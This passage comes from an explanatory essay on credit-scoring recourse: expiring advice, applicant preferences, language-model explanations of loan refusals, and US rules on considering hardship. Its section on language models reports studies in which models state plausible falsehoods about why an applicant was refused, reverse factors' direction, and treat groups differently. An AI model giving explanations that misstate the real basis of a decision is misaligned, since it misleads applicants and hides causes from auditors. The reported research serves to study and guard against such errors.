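|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two features available, the search found a plan for only about half of the applicants. The network seems to do much better, but more than half of its plans led to profiles less likely than the ones people started with. Some of those plans may be impossible to carry out. On real credit records, the network's success rate fell from 88% to 75% when each person could change only a random selection of features.

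Accommodating people's preferences harmed the plans less than imposing outright limits. The share of people advised to change the feature they least wanted to change fell from 85% when the network ignored preferences to 3% when it weighted the penalty for each change by their rankings. Almost all the plans still succeeded, but the share that were plausible fell from 89% to 53%.

Budde and colleagues drew these preferences at random because they had no representative data on real ones. Real limits probably occur together, since someone who can't earn more will often be unable to save more either. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many real applicants would be left without a plan. The basic problem would remain, though, because each option that a person rules out can only shrink the set of plans.

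In the same paper's case study on fairness, Budde and colleagues gave each simulated person a race at random, so race had no connection to income, savings or anything else in the data. Each person could change only two features. The researchers made income and savings more likely to be changeable for 90% of white people but only 5% of the others. For everyone else, the loan's amount or duration was more likely to be changeable.

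Once the researchers added individual limits, racial groups differed in how much effort the advice required and how plausible it was, and non-white women fared worst. Women's advice already required more effort than men's before these limits were added. The racial gap follows from the assumption that race affects what people can change, so the case study is not evidence that real lenders' advice has such a gap. It does show that an audit could miss such a gap if it assumes everyone has the same options.

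### What the lender does not know

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object that such methods rest on hidden assumptions about people's lives. One is that changes to different features can be compared using how much each feature varies in the lender's data. The data may show that a $1,800 repayment is common, but not that Maria would have to borrow the money from her sister. Another is that changing a feature affects only the loan decision. Working longer hours might improve someone's score but leave nobody at home to look after a parent.

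The obvious way to fit advice to applicants' circumstances is to ask them. GAM Coach, an interactive research tool, lets people state which features they can change, how far and with how much difficulty, and then proposes plans to match. They can adjust their answers and try again. It works with generalised additive models, in which each feature contributes separately to the score, as in Maria's formula. Beretta's Feature Space Navigator goes further by setting no limits in advance. Users change the features themselves and judge what is realistic.

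Asking applicants what they can't change is easier than asking about past setbacks to help score them, because applicants have little reason to lie about what they can't change. Someone who falsely says that they can't reduce their card balance only gets worse advice. Budde and colleagues make this argument for taking applicants at their word, but add that the argument might fail if governments or others offered extra help to people with few options.

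It also reduces the privacy problem, because Maria can mark her income as fixed without explaining that she looks after her father. The lender still learns that she does not expect to earn more, so it would have to keep her answers away from whoever decides on the loan.

With a formula as simple as Maria's, the lender could avoid asking about her circumstances. It could write: "You need 54 more points. Each month of on-time payments in your current job adds 3, and each $50 you repay on your card adds 1." Maria could work out her own plan in private. This would not work for a model with interactions, where the effect of one change depends on the applicant's other characteristics.

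Neither approach helps someone whose limits rule out every plan. Budde and colleagues quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's earlier concern that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often and have the least time, money and energy to pursue it. A tool can at least show such a person that no change they can make would alter this lender's decision, which might save them months of effort.

### Advice that expires

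Suppose a regional downturn starts while Maria is carrying out her plan, and the lender raises its cut-off to 520. Whichever plan she chose, she will finish it with 500 points, 20 below the new cut-off.

| Original plan | What she would need at a cut-off of 520 |
|---|---|
| Cut card use to 26% | Cut it to 6%, repaying another $1,000 |
| Wait 6 months and cut card use to 44% | Wait 6 months and cut it to 24%, repaying another $1,000 |
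| Wait 18 months | Wait 25 months |

If she has spent her savings on the card, she also enters the downturn without them. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) uses the term "unfortunate counterfactual events" for such cases, in which someone receives advice that a later change to the model makes invalid.

The search for the least costly change makes this more likely. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, proved under simplifying assumptions that cheaper advice has a higher expected chance of failing after a model update, because it leaves people closer to the boundary between refusal and approval. One of their results covers a boundary that moves evenly for everyone, much like a higher cut-off:

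Share of advice that fails = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here δ is the distance the boundary moves, and 1/ρ is the average margin by which people who follow the advice clear the old boundary. The formula assumes that margins follow an exponential distribution, so small margins are more common than large ones. Raising the cut-off by 20 points makes 86% of the advice fail if the average margin is 10 points, and 39% if it is 40 points. Maria's plans have no margin, so any increase in the cut-off makes them fail.

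Even small corrections to a data set can invalidate earlier advice. Rawal and colleagues retrained models on a German credit data set after other researchers had corrected errors in it. The share of earlier advice that failed ranged from none to all, depending on the model and the method used to generate the advice.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, found a similar problem in 2,102 real small-business loans from California, made between 1989 and 2012. They generated advice for one logistic regression model and tested it on another trained on data from a different period. Advice from two standard methods succeeded only 31% and 16% of the time. Their own method looks for a change that would still work under the worst of many slightly altered models, and its advice succeeded 98% of the time. That advice required about twice as much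 change as one standard method and slightly less than the other.

A downturn can also make advice fail even if the model stays the same. Under the version of Maria's formula that deducts 5 points for each percentage point by which county unemployment exceeds the national rate, her score would fall by 20 points if that gap grew by four percentage points. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, studied this kind of drift by keeping the model fixed while applicants' features followed trends. In their simulated loan data, advice from the existing methods worked for 78 to 92% of people at the first check, but for only 7 to 39% fifty time steps later.

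De Toni and colleagues propose an alternative method that forecasts how each person's features will drift and chooses actions that should still work at a given future date. It succeeded 72% of the time at the end of the simulation, though results varied widely between runs. It advised people to change their income, which was subject to the trend, while the other methods left income out of their advice. A local economy is much harder to forecast than a simulation, and the researchers could not test the method on real repeat applications because banks rarely share such data. They also reject simply giving people new advice when they return, since that advice also takes time to carry out and can expire.

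Advice can become less reliable when many applicants follow it. Maria could pay off her card with a loan from a friend that doesn't appear on any credit record. Her score would rise without her finances improving. If many applicants did the same, low card use would become a weaker sign of low risk, and a retrained model might give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines such shifts and finds that standard methods for generating advice can inadvertently encourage people to game the model.

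### Who should carry the risk of change?

A lender could protect Maria by asking for 520 points from the start. She would then have to repay another $1,000 or wait another seven months, which would prove unnecessary if the downturn never came.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that such safety margins are unfair as well as demanding for applicants. Advice is most likely to survive a model update when it moves people towards profiles for which approved applicants clearly outnumber refused ones in the data, and these profiles mostly reflect how the majority behaves. Across dozens of data sets, advice that was more likely to survive was usually associated with a larger gap between groups in "social burden", a measure that combines how often a group is refused with how much its members must change.

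They would rather share the risk with the lender. When a lender updates its model, it can usually train several that predict about equally well, and could choose the one under which the most past advice still works. If a person's advice has a chance p of still working under one randomly chosen model, the chance that it works under at least one of k models is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 50% and three models, the chance is 87.5%.

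However, the lender can use only one model for everyone, and the one that suits Maria may not suit another applicant. Even so, Ganesh and colleagues found that choosing among 10 models kept more advice valid, and choosing among 100 kept even more. Advice that initially had almost no chance of staying valid gained little. Such a commitment also binds only the lender that makes it, whereas a lower card balance may help Maria with other lenders too.

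Choosing a different model would not help Maria if the lender raised its cut-off because loans in her region had become riskier. The lender could instead promise to apply the old cut-off to anyone who completes their plan within, say, six months. It would then make some loans it now considers too risky, so it would probably want to limit the promise. If it will not promise anything, it should at least tell her that the plan depends on the current cut-off.

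### Targets or instructions?

Advice to Maria can set a target, such as "reduce your card use to 26%", or name an action, such as "use your tax refund to pay down your card". Singh and colleagues call the second kind a directive explanation. In their 2021 study, 54 people ranked three explanations in each of 15 loan scenarios. They put specific instructions first in 49% of the rankings, general ones such as "reduce your total debt" in 26%, and a target alone in 25%.

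The participants played loan officers choosing what to send a customer, so they may have misjudged what customers want. They were less keen on instructions about income. In one scenario, the lender had refused a man who earned $30,000 but would have approved him at $42,000. The instructions suggested a promotion, a new job or a second job, and many participants found this condescending or impolite. One pointed out that the man might not be able to earn more.

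*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports two further studies with 165 people, who considered scenarios about loans and about employees likely to resign. Participants again found instructions the most useful for working out what to do. The questionnaire also includes items on whether the information is relevant to "my personal circumstances" and helps the person correct misunderstandings about their situation. But the scenarios were hypothetical, so participants did not have to find the money or time to follow the advice.

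In the second study of *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked 960 people which explanation a fictional loan applicant would prefer. For refused loans, they found no significant difference in preference between counterfactual explanations, which give targets, and lists of the most important features. For approved loans, people preferred the lists. They did not test instructions, so their result does not conflict with the studies that favoured instructions.

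Preferences in the 2021 study depended on the participant as well as the scenario, so a lender could give every applicant the target and let them decide whether to see suggested actions. Maria could skip the suggestions about finding a better job and look only at the ones about her card.

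## Can language models add context without misstating the decision?

A lender could use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to word the actions that a tool suggests to Maria. The model could also mention the factory closure or her layoff, which a list of stock reasons can't do. But a fluent sentence about her circumstances may misstate why the lender refused her.

### From ranking to narrative

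*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method, in which a credit model scores the applicant, SHAP ranks the features by how much they contributed to the score, and a language model turns the ranking into a few paragraphs. Readers understood these narratives better than raw SHAP values and preferred them.

The language model needs more than the ranking to write a readable explanation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) also include the applicant's profile in the prompt, alongside averages for accepted applicants. They ask for at most 250 words, including what the applicant should do next.

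A lender can add personal or local context to an explanation by putting facts the credit model never used into the applicant's profile. The language model can also add context as it writes, based on common associations it learned from its training text, such as that a new job means an unstable income. The lender has much less control over these associations than over the profile.

Suppose Maria's lender uses the original formula and adds to her profile that she lost her last job when the factory closed. The language model might write, "Because the closure left you in a new job, we could not be confident that your income was stable." This sounds considerate and gets the facts about her life right, but the formula has no term for the closure or for stable income. It gave her 6 points for 6 months in her job, and would have given the same to someone who had left a secure job for a better one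 6 months earlier.

US rules would not allow this sentence among the reasons for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues point out that adverse action notices are partly meant to discourage discrimination, which they can't do if a lender can replace the real reason with an innocuous one. If the real reason was a penalty on Maria's postcode, a sympathetic sentence about the closure would hide it.

### Copying the reasons or guessing them

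Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested how much it matters to give the language model the feature ranking. They trained two credit models on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub and asked three language models to list the most important features for each of 500 borrowers.

When the prompt contained the ranking, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, a feature name that said "past 2 months" instead of "past 2 years". These outputs were bare lists, so it is unclear whether the models would have kept to the ranking in a full letter.

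In the second test, the language models received the borrower's features and predicted risk but no ranking of the features, and had to name the top four themselves. The table shows how many of the four were correct on average.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
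| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 17% right. Three of the six results without examples are well below that, which suggests that the language models relied on general ideas about credit that did not match these credit models. Even in the best case, about two of the four reasons were wrong. A lender that skips the attribution and asks a language model why it refused someone will probably get a convincing answer that does not explain the actual decision.

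### Errors in credit narratives

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested language models that did have the ranking but wrote free text. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four data sets, which cover loan applications from 1970s Germany, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and law school applicants. The prediction models did not use protected attributes, which in the credit data were sex, age and being a foreign worker.

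Five language models then explained each decision using prompts that disclosed the protected attributes, left them out, or changed the value of one while keeping everything else the same. Prompts that included the attributes also included a statement that the prediction model had not used them. Changing one value isolates the effect of the label, because a change in tone when the prompt gives a 45-year-old's age as 25 can't be due to the applicant's record.

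Another language model extracted the claims from each narrative, and the researchers compared these with the SHAP values and the applicant's profile. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The table gives the accuracy on the credit data with protected attributes disclosed. "Direction" means whether the narrative correctly described a feature as helping or hurting.

| Language model | Applicant's facts | Direction | Order of importance |
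|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Many of the errors in direction came from having no checking account, no known savings, or a credit history labelled "critical", which sound bad but helped the applicant in this data. GPT-4o mini described these wrongly every time. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". Across the four data sets, 86% of the errors in direction presented a point in someone's favour as a reason for the decision against them.

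Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found the same kind of error with a much smaller language model. In one loan decision they audited, the language model reversed the direction of three of the four factors it was given. In their credit model, income raised the estimated risk for roughly half the applicants and lowered it for the rest, so a language model can't infer the direction from the feature's name.

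Misstating the decision is a particular problem when the explanation involves hardship. Under the version of Maria's formula with the layoff discount, her layoff earned her 50 points. But a layoff sounds like bad news, so a language model could easily list it as a reason for the refusal.

### Differences between groups

In the credit data, GPT-4o mini tended to present the checking account as the main reason regardless of the SHAP values. According to SHAP, it was the main reason for 57% of men but only 38% of women. As a result, the narratives gave the correct main reason for 90% of men and 65% of women. The same tendency affected older applicants when the prompt left out protected attributes, and the order of importance was correct 64% of the time for people aged 30 or over, compared with 86% for younger people.

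Tone also differed, which the researchers scored from −1 (only negative words) to 1 (only positive words). When the prompt gave the age of applicants aged 30 or over as 25, GPT-4o mini's average score fell from 0.04 to −0.03. Ministral 14B wrote more negatively about women's profiles than men's, even when the prompt labelled the women as men (an average of 0.03, against 0.12 for actual men). More of the women had overdrawn accounts, which the model tended to describe harshly, but this explains only part of the gap. The differences are small, and the word list used to score tone was made for product reviews, so it is unclear whether an applicant would notice them.

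Coverage, meaning which features a narrative mentions, differed less in credit. With age hidden, GPT-4o mini mentioned 3.1% of the less important features for older applicants and 1.0% for younger ones. Most of the extra mentions were of long employment or a long credit history, which older applicants more often have, so the difference may simply be good personalisation.

The results from education and employment are more striking, but they may not carry over to lending. GPT-4o mini's narratives for 37 of 39 Saudi employees presented having one to five years of experience as a disadvantage, when it had helped them. More women than men had that much experience, so the narratives were right about whether the most important feature helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

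The Portuguese data come closest to testing personal circumstances, because they include health. When the prompt described students in good health as in bad health, GPT-4o mini's mentions of health rose from 2% to 44%. In its narratives for students who really were in poor health, nearly half of the mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt said otherwise. If "laid off after a factory closure, not used in the score" were added to Maria's profile, a model could similarly claim that the layoff affected her score.

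A true disclaimer can also cause problems. A statement that characteristics such as race had played no role appeared in 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives for non-white law school applicants, but in only 12% of those for white applicants. Because narratives were limited to 250 words, the disclaimer displaced other content. Narratives with the disclaimer mentioned 11% of the less important features, compared with 24% in narratives without it.

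### Advice that leads to a second refusal

An explanation that gives a correct reason for a refusal can still be bad advice if it leaves out another. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied refusals under fixed rules for computer access and for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, but not for credit. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. A language model mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced them and reapplied, the housing agency would refuse it again because of the home.

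Arunkumar asked 20 language models to explain such refusals and calculated whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the decision. Where a refusal had several reasons, changing those facts could reverse it in 92 to 99% of cases for the five most advanced models and 23 to 70% for the smallest. With four or more independent reasons, the most advanced averaged 84%. The specific changes that models proposed worked less often. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the person refused, following their advice exactly would have reversed the decision for 8 to 56% of the explanations, depending on the model.

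Maria's formula is more flexible than these rules, because a large enough improvement in one feature can make up for the others. But suppose her lender also refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than 12 months. If the only advice in her letter is to cut her card use to 26%, she can repay $2,700, reach 500 points and be refused again.

Tests of whether a narrative matches the attribution may not catch misleading advice. In an example from Van den Bulck and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advises an applicant for a 48-month loan to ask for one "closer to 18 months", roughly the average among approved applicants. The narrative scored 100% for facts, direction and order, but these measures don't test whether the lender would approve an 18-month loan. Similar advice could mislead Maria, because matching the average card use of approved applicants in her county would not be enough for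 approval.

### Training a model to explain politely

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a single small language model, Qwen3-4B, both to decide on US mortgage applications from 2024 and to explain the decisions. They first trained it on 30,000 answers written by GPT-5, then rewarded it for matching lenders' real decisions in 15,000 cases. Finally, they used 1,000 cases to reward it for writing to applicants in simple language with plenty of polite phrases.

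In its explanations for loan officers, the trained model matched the lender's decision 84.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for boosted trees and 63.9% for GPT-5. Approving everyone would have matched about 75% of the time. Participants in an online study preferred the trained model's letters to the untrained model's in 418 of 536 comparisons. They also rated them higher for fairness (4.55 versus 4.18 out of 5) and for practical next steps (4.05 versus 3.44). Three loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations for officers in 24 of 30 comparisons.

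These ratings measure what readers liked, but nobody tested whether the reasons in a letter had driven the decision. The model wrote each explanation before deciding, which links the two more closely than explaining afterwards, but it could still have relied on something it didn't mention. The researchers had removed the applicant's race from the input, but it still included the median income and the share of minority residents in the property's neighbourhood.

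Cheng and colleagues' figures for the letters to applicants suggest that training for tone materially changed the decisions, although they conclude that it did not. Accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 82.5%, but the figures imply that the share of applications the model approved rose from about 74% to 87%. It would have approved about 59% of the applicants whom lenders had refused, up from 30%. The instructions for loan officers produced no such shift. Perhaps the model was more likely to approve an application after writing an encouraging letter. A lender can avoid this risk by letting a separate credit model decide before anyone writes the letter.

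### Safeguards and their costs

Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt removed most of the differences in coverage and tone that came from the labels. It did not remove the errors caused by other features, and in the Saudi data it made GPT-4o mini invent values more often, in 20 of 38 cases instead of 6. Only the two most expensive language models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the attributes were left out, though samples of 100 could have missed small differences. Leaving Maria's layoff out of the prompt would prevent a model from misusing it, but would also make the explanation less personal because the model couldn't acknowledge the layoff.

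The large closed models are more accurate, but using them reduces applicants' privacy because the lender would have to send their profiles to another company. A lender can run a small language model on its own computers.

A second safeguard is to check the finished text. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, had a language model extract each feature's rank, direction and value from a narrative. A simple program compared these with the SHAP table, and a language model then corrected any errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of correction cut the number of narratives flagged as wrong from 30 to 3 out of 100. For the 20 credit narratives, the number fell from 3 to 1. The checker sometimes flagged correct narratives. Adding a step to improve the flow of the writing made the order of feature importance less accurate on four of the five data sets.

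This check limits personalisation very little, since the narrative can still discuss the applicant's own record. But it only looks for mistakes about the listed features. A narrative could pass even if it gave the closure as the reason for Maria's short time in her job, as long as it got the job's rank, direction and length right. A lender would need a further check that rejects any cause missing from the attribution, but that check would also remove some harmless sentences that make a letter feel personal.

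Advice needs its own test, which the lender can do by running the proposed changes through its scoring formula and other rules before sending the letter. Arunkumar's results suggest that supplying the right answer in advance is not enough. When three small models received the smallest change that would work, their advice still worked in only 30 to 69% of cases. Asking language models to list every reason helped most of them but made their explanations longer. Testing the advice limits it to changes that the lender's system can evaluate, so a suggestion to see a debt adviser would have to appear separately, without any promise about the score.

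The safest way to handle local conditions is probably to keep them out of the language model. The lender's staff could write the background sentence about county unemployment, and ordinary software could add it after the checks. None of these studies tested this approach, and it would give everyone in the county the same sentence, including people whose jobs were never at risk. A fixed sentence could also tell Maria whether anyone had read her note about the layoff, but it could not respond to what she wrote.

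## How can applicants have their circumstances considered?

If Maria writes to her lender about the layoff, US law may require the lender to consider her letter, even though the formula doesn't use that information. The lender only has to do this if Maria asks, and it can still refuse her again after considering the letter.

### A duty to consider, on request

Under section 1002.6(b)(6)(ii) of Regulation B, applicants can ask a lender to consider information that tends to indicate that their credit history "does not accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness". The lender must consider "any information the applicant may present" of this kind if it uses credit history to evaluate similar applicants for similar credit (CFPB, *Rules concerning evaluation of applications*).

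This wording seems to cover more than errors. Maria did miss a payment, so she can't dispute the entry, but she can argue that it makes her look riskier than she is, because she missed the payment after the factory closed and has since found work.

The section does not specify how much weight the lender must give Maria's information or how soon it must respond, and it does not require lenders to tell applicants that they can ask. The duty applies while a lender is evaluating an applicant and gives no right of appeal, so after a refusal Maria may have to apply again. In the EU, by contrast, she could request a review of an automated assessment.

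The same section protects some kinds of income more strongly. A lender that counts income must judge part-time wages, benefits and alimony by the applicant's actual circumstances, without relying on statistics about a group. If Maria's new job were part-time, the lender could not discount her wages on the grounds that part-time workers often lose their jobs. It can still deduct points for her missed payment because of how other people with missed payments behaved.

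Regulation B also bars lenders from assuming that people who have children, or might have them, will lose income as a result. Under the same regulation, an applicant can ask the lender after a divorce to consider an account in a former spouse's name, if they can show that it accurately reflects their own creditworthiness. This could help someone who always paid the household's bills from a partner's account.

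### Does a layoff notice count?

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.6*, deals with payment records and does not mention hardship. It allows a lender to limit the types of credit history it considers, provided it applies the same limits to everyone regardless of sex, marital status or any other protected characteristic. If an applicant asks, the lender must also consider records of those types that no credit bureau has reported. So if Maria asked, a lender that counts car loans would have to consider proof that she repaid one to a dealer who doesn't report to the bureaus. If the lender ignores rent payments even when they appear in a credit report, the comment does not require it to consider her rent receipts.

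The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) regulates credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members. An employee of a company that sold verified records of payments such as utility bills asked the NCUA whether federal credit unions had to consider those records. Its associate general counsel replied in *Federal Credit Union (FCU) Compliance with §202.6(b)(6)* (2010) that they did if a member asked and the information met the rule's criteria, even if the credit union normally relied on reports from a single bureau. The letter does not discuss layoffs or illness, or what a credit union must do to show that it has considered the information.

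Neither document settles whether Maria's lender has to consider her layoff notice, because the notice is not a payment record. The words "any information" support her case. The lender might argue that it can limit what it considers, but the comment allows this only for credit history and credit references. Her case would probably be stronger if she also sent proof of the bills she kept paying while out of work, since that is evidence of how she handles debt.

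The CFPB's comments do accept that the same fact can mean different things for different people. A loan officer may consider an applicant's age when judging a short time in a job, because a young person may have just started working. Considering the closure when judging Maria's six months in her job would be much the same.

### A note in the credit file

Maria could instead try to put her explanation in her credit file, where any lender that checks the file might see it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, someone who disputes an item can add a brief statement if the credit bureau's investigation does not resolve the dispute. The bureau can limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the person write it. Later reports containing the item must generally note the dispute and include the statement or a summary. The person doesn't have to prove what they write. However, the right applies to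 disputed information, and Maria agrees that she missed the payment.

The UK equivalent is a notice of correction of up to 200 words, under the Consumer Credit Act 1974. Someone who thinks an entry is incorrect and likely to harm them first asks the credit reference agency to remove or amend it. If the agency does not remove it, the person can require the agency to add their notice and include it with any information based on that entry. The agency can ask the regulator to intervene if it considers a notice unsuitable, for example because it is defamatory or frivolous. People also use these notices to explain accurate entries, such as arrears after an illness, although the legal right is about errors.

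Neither law obliges a lender to change its decision. The formula applied to Maria uses three numbers, so a statement in her file would have no effect unless a person noticed it and had the authority to act on it. The statement would also disclose her layoff to every lender that received the report. Writing directly to one lender is more private, and it helps her more under Regulation B because the rule requires a request from the applicant.

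### How can an automated lender comply?

Section 1002.6 does not require a person to consider the information, but the information has to be able to affect the decision. If Maria's lender attached her letter to the file and ran the same formula again, it would get 446 again, and could hardly claim to have considered what she wrote.

The simplest solution is for an employee to read the letter. The CFPB's comments allow a lender to combine a statistical score with human judgment of other factors without the score losing its legal status as "demonstrably and statistically sound". Lenders care about that status because only scoring systems that have it may use age as a predictive variable.

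Software can also consider some kinds of extra information. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages, has an automated underwriting program called Desktop Underwriter (DU) that can identify rent payments in a borrower's bank data and use them to "positively supplement" its risk assessment, according to Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU*. For this, at least one borrower must have rented for 12 months at $300 a month or more, and must have a limited credit history, no credit score or no mortgage on their credit report. Similar software could confirm that Maria's wages had resumed, but the bank data alone would not show why her old wages stopped.

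### Hardship rules for mortgages

For serious credit problems, Fannie Mae lets a person check the borrower's story and enter the result in DU as a code. From August 2013 to September 2016, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages, ran a scheme called Back to Work for people hurt by the recession. HUD's *Back to Work* (2013), the US housing department letter that set up the scheme, acknowledged that these borrowers' credit histories "may not fully reflect their true ability or propensity to repay". The duty in Regulation B is based on a similar idea.

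| | Fannie Mae | Back to Work |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A one-off event beyond the borrower's control that causes a sudden, significant and prolonged fall in income, or a catastrophic rise in financial obligations | An event beyond the borrower's control that costs them work or income and cuts household income by at least 20% for at least six months |
| Proof | Documents such as a layoff notice, medical bills or a divorce decree, and a written explanation | Records of the lost job or income, and at least an hour of individual housing counselling |
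| Who checks it | The mortgage lender | The mortgage lender |
| What it can change | The wait after a foreclosure falls from seven years to three | The borrower may qualify 12 months after a foreclosure, or after re-establishing good credit |

Under the Fannie Mae rule reproduced in *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, the written explanation must show that the borrower had no reasonable option but to default. Even then, the lender makes the final decision on whether the credit history is acceptable, according to Fannie Mae's *Significant Derogatory Credit Events* (2019).

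DU cannot identify whether a hardship caused a foreclosure, so the lender has to find out. Fannie Mae's *Prior Derogatory Credit Event* (2017) gives the example of John, who abruptly lost his job and went through a foreclosure five years ago. Under the normal seven-year rule, he would have to wait another two years. His lender confirms that the job loss caused the foreclosure, enters "Confirmed CR FC EC" in the application, keeps the proof on file and runs DU again. DU then disregards the foreclosure when assessing his eligibility. If the waiting period was the only reason he had failed, DU would have shown the lender a message about this option. John must still meet the other requirements, including borrowing no more than 90% of the home's value.

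This method seems to suit automated lending well because a person judges the evidence, the software receives one clear fact, and the file shows why the result changed. But the hardship codes in Fannie Mae's *DU Credit Report Analysis* (2025) cover bankruptcies and foreclosures, so they would not help with a missed card payment like Maria's.

If extenuating circumstances contributed to other bad credit, Fannie Mae's *Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015) allows a lender to assess the application by hand. But the lender then loses a limited waiver of the promises it makes to Fannie Mae about the quality of the loan. This makes assessing the application by hand riskier for the lender, which may have to buy the loan back if it breaks one of those promises.

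Back to Work covered late payments as well as foreclosures. The lender had to review the borrower's credit problems and decide whether they came from the economic event, an inability to manage debt or a disregard for financial obligations. The borrower needed good credit before the event and at least 12 months of good credit after it. If the employer had gone out of business, public evidence of the closure and proof of unemployment benefits could replace the employer's confirmation. A local event could therefore support one borrower's explanation without changing other residents' scores.

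Suppose Maria's factory closed 13 months ago, and she spent seven months without work before starting her current job. She missed the payment 10 months ago, three months after the closure. Under a scheme like Back to Work, she would meet the requirement that the missed payment came after the job loss, but she would be two months short of the required year of good credit.

The FHA's 20% threshold is easy to apply, but it can exclude applicants who lost more income than others who qualify. Someone whose monthly income falls from $4,000 to $3,300 for a year loses $8,400 but does not qualify, because the fall is only 17.5%. Someone whose monthly income falls from $4,000 to $3,100 for six months loses $5,400 and qualifies, because the fall is 22.5%. Fannie Mae's terms "significant" and "prolonged" could cover both cases, but lenders might interpret them differently.

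The two definitions also leave out different people. Catastrophic medical bills can meet Fannie Mae's definition, while the FHA's required a loss of income. A person who gradually cut their hours to look after a parent might struggle to meet either, since one requires a sudden fall in income and both require an event beyond the borrower's control.

The rules do not show how many borrowers used these routes or how well they repaid. Fannie Mae's three-year wait and the FHA's one-year wait therefore show what each institution would accept, but Maria's lender can't use them to work out how large a discount for a layoff should be.

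### From Maria's letter to a new decision

Before anyone spends time on Maria's documents, her lender could check whether they might change the result. DU does something similar when a borrower disputes an item in a credit report. It first assesses the application with the item included. If that doesn't lead to approval, DU reassesses it without the item, and the lender has to investigate the dispute only if this second assessment leads to approval. If the item is accurate and the debt is the borrower's, the lender can't use that approval, though it may be able to assess the loan manually.

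Without the missed payment, Maria's score would be 546, which is enough for approval, so the lender should read her letter. If the lender had applied the layoff discount instead of removing the missed payment, it would have calculated a score of 496 and might have rejected her letter without reading it.

The review could then go as follows:

1. Maria asks the lender to consider her layoff when she reapplies. She encloses the layoff notice, bank statements from before and after the closure, and her recent payslips.
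2. An employee confirms that the closure came before the missed payment and that her wages have resumed.
3. The employee enters a code for a documented layoff. The software applies the discount, which raises her score to 496.
4. The lender's policy sends anyone within 10 points of the cut-off to a loan officer. The officer sees from her payslips that she can afford the repayments, and approves the loan.

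The file would read something like "Score 446, adjusted to 496 for a documented layoff. Approved after checking wages." An auditor could later see how the layoff changed the score and what the officer's review added. Without an officer, the applicant would still have been 4 points short of approval, which she could make up by repaying $200.

The lender could also use such records to help test whether the layoff discount is justified, by comparing the loans it coded this way with the rest. The comparison would be imperfect, because an officer would have checked some of these borrowers' wages, and people who send in documents may be more organised than people who do not.

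### Who gets a hearing?

Lenders would save a lot of money by checking a reported setback only if the applicant would pass without the entries it affected. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants report a setback and each check costs $30. Checking everyone costs $30,000. If only 200 would pass without the affected entries, checking those 200 costs $6,000. The other 800 may feel ignored, so the lender should tell them that it would have refused them even if it had accepted everything they wrote.

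Delay is harder to avoid. The Back to Work mortgage programme required borrowers to finish counselling at least 30 days before applying. That wait might be tolerable for someone seeking a mortgage, but not for someone who needs a loan to repair the car they drive to work. Maria will qualify in 18 months without a review, so a review helps her more the sooner it is finished.

Reviewers may also disagree with one another. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) investigated why people generally prefer a human to an algorithm for reviewing algorithmic decisions in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They suggest that people want control over the process to improve their chances, and see a human as easier to influence. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review, which fits this theory.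 If human reviewers are in fact easier to influence, the flexibility that applicants value is also a source of unfairness.

The fixed list of documents suggested earlier would reduce this problem. The lender can also have two employees assess the same letters without seeing each other's decisions. If they disagree on 30 out of 100, the outcome for those 30 applicants depends on who reads their letter, and the policy probably needs clearer criteria.

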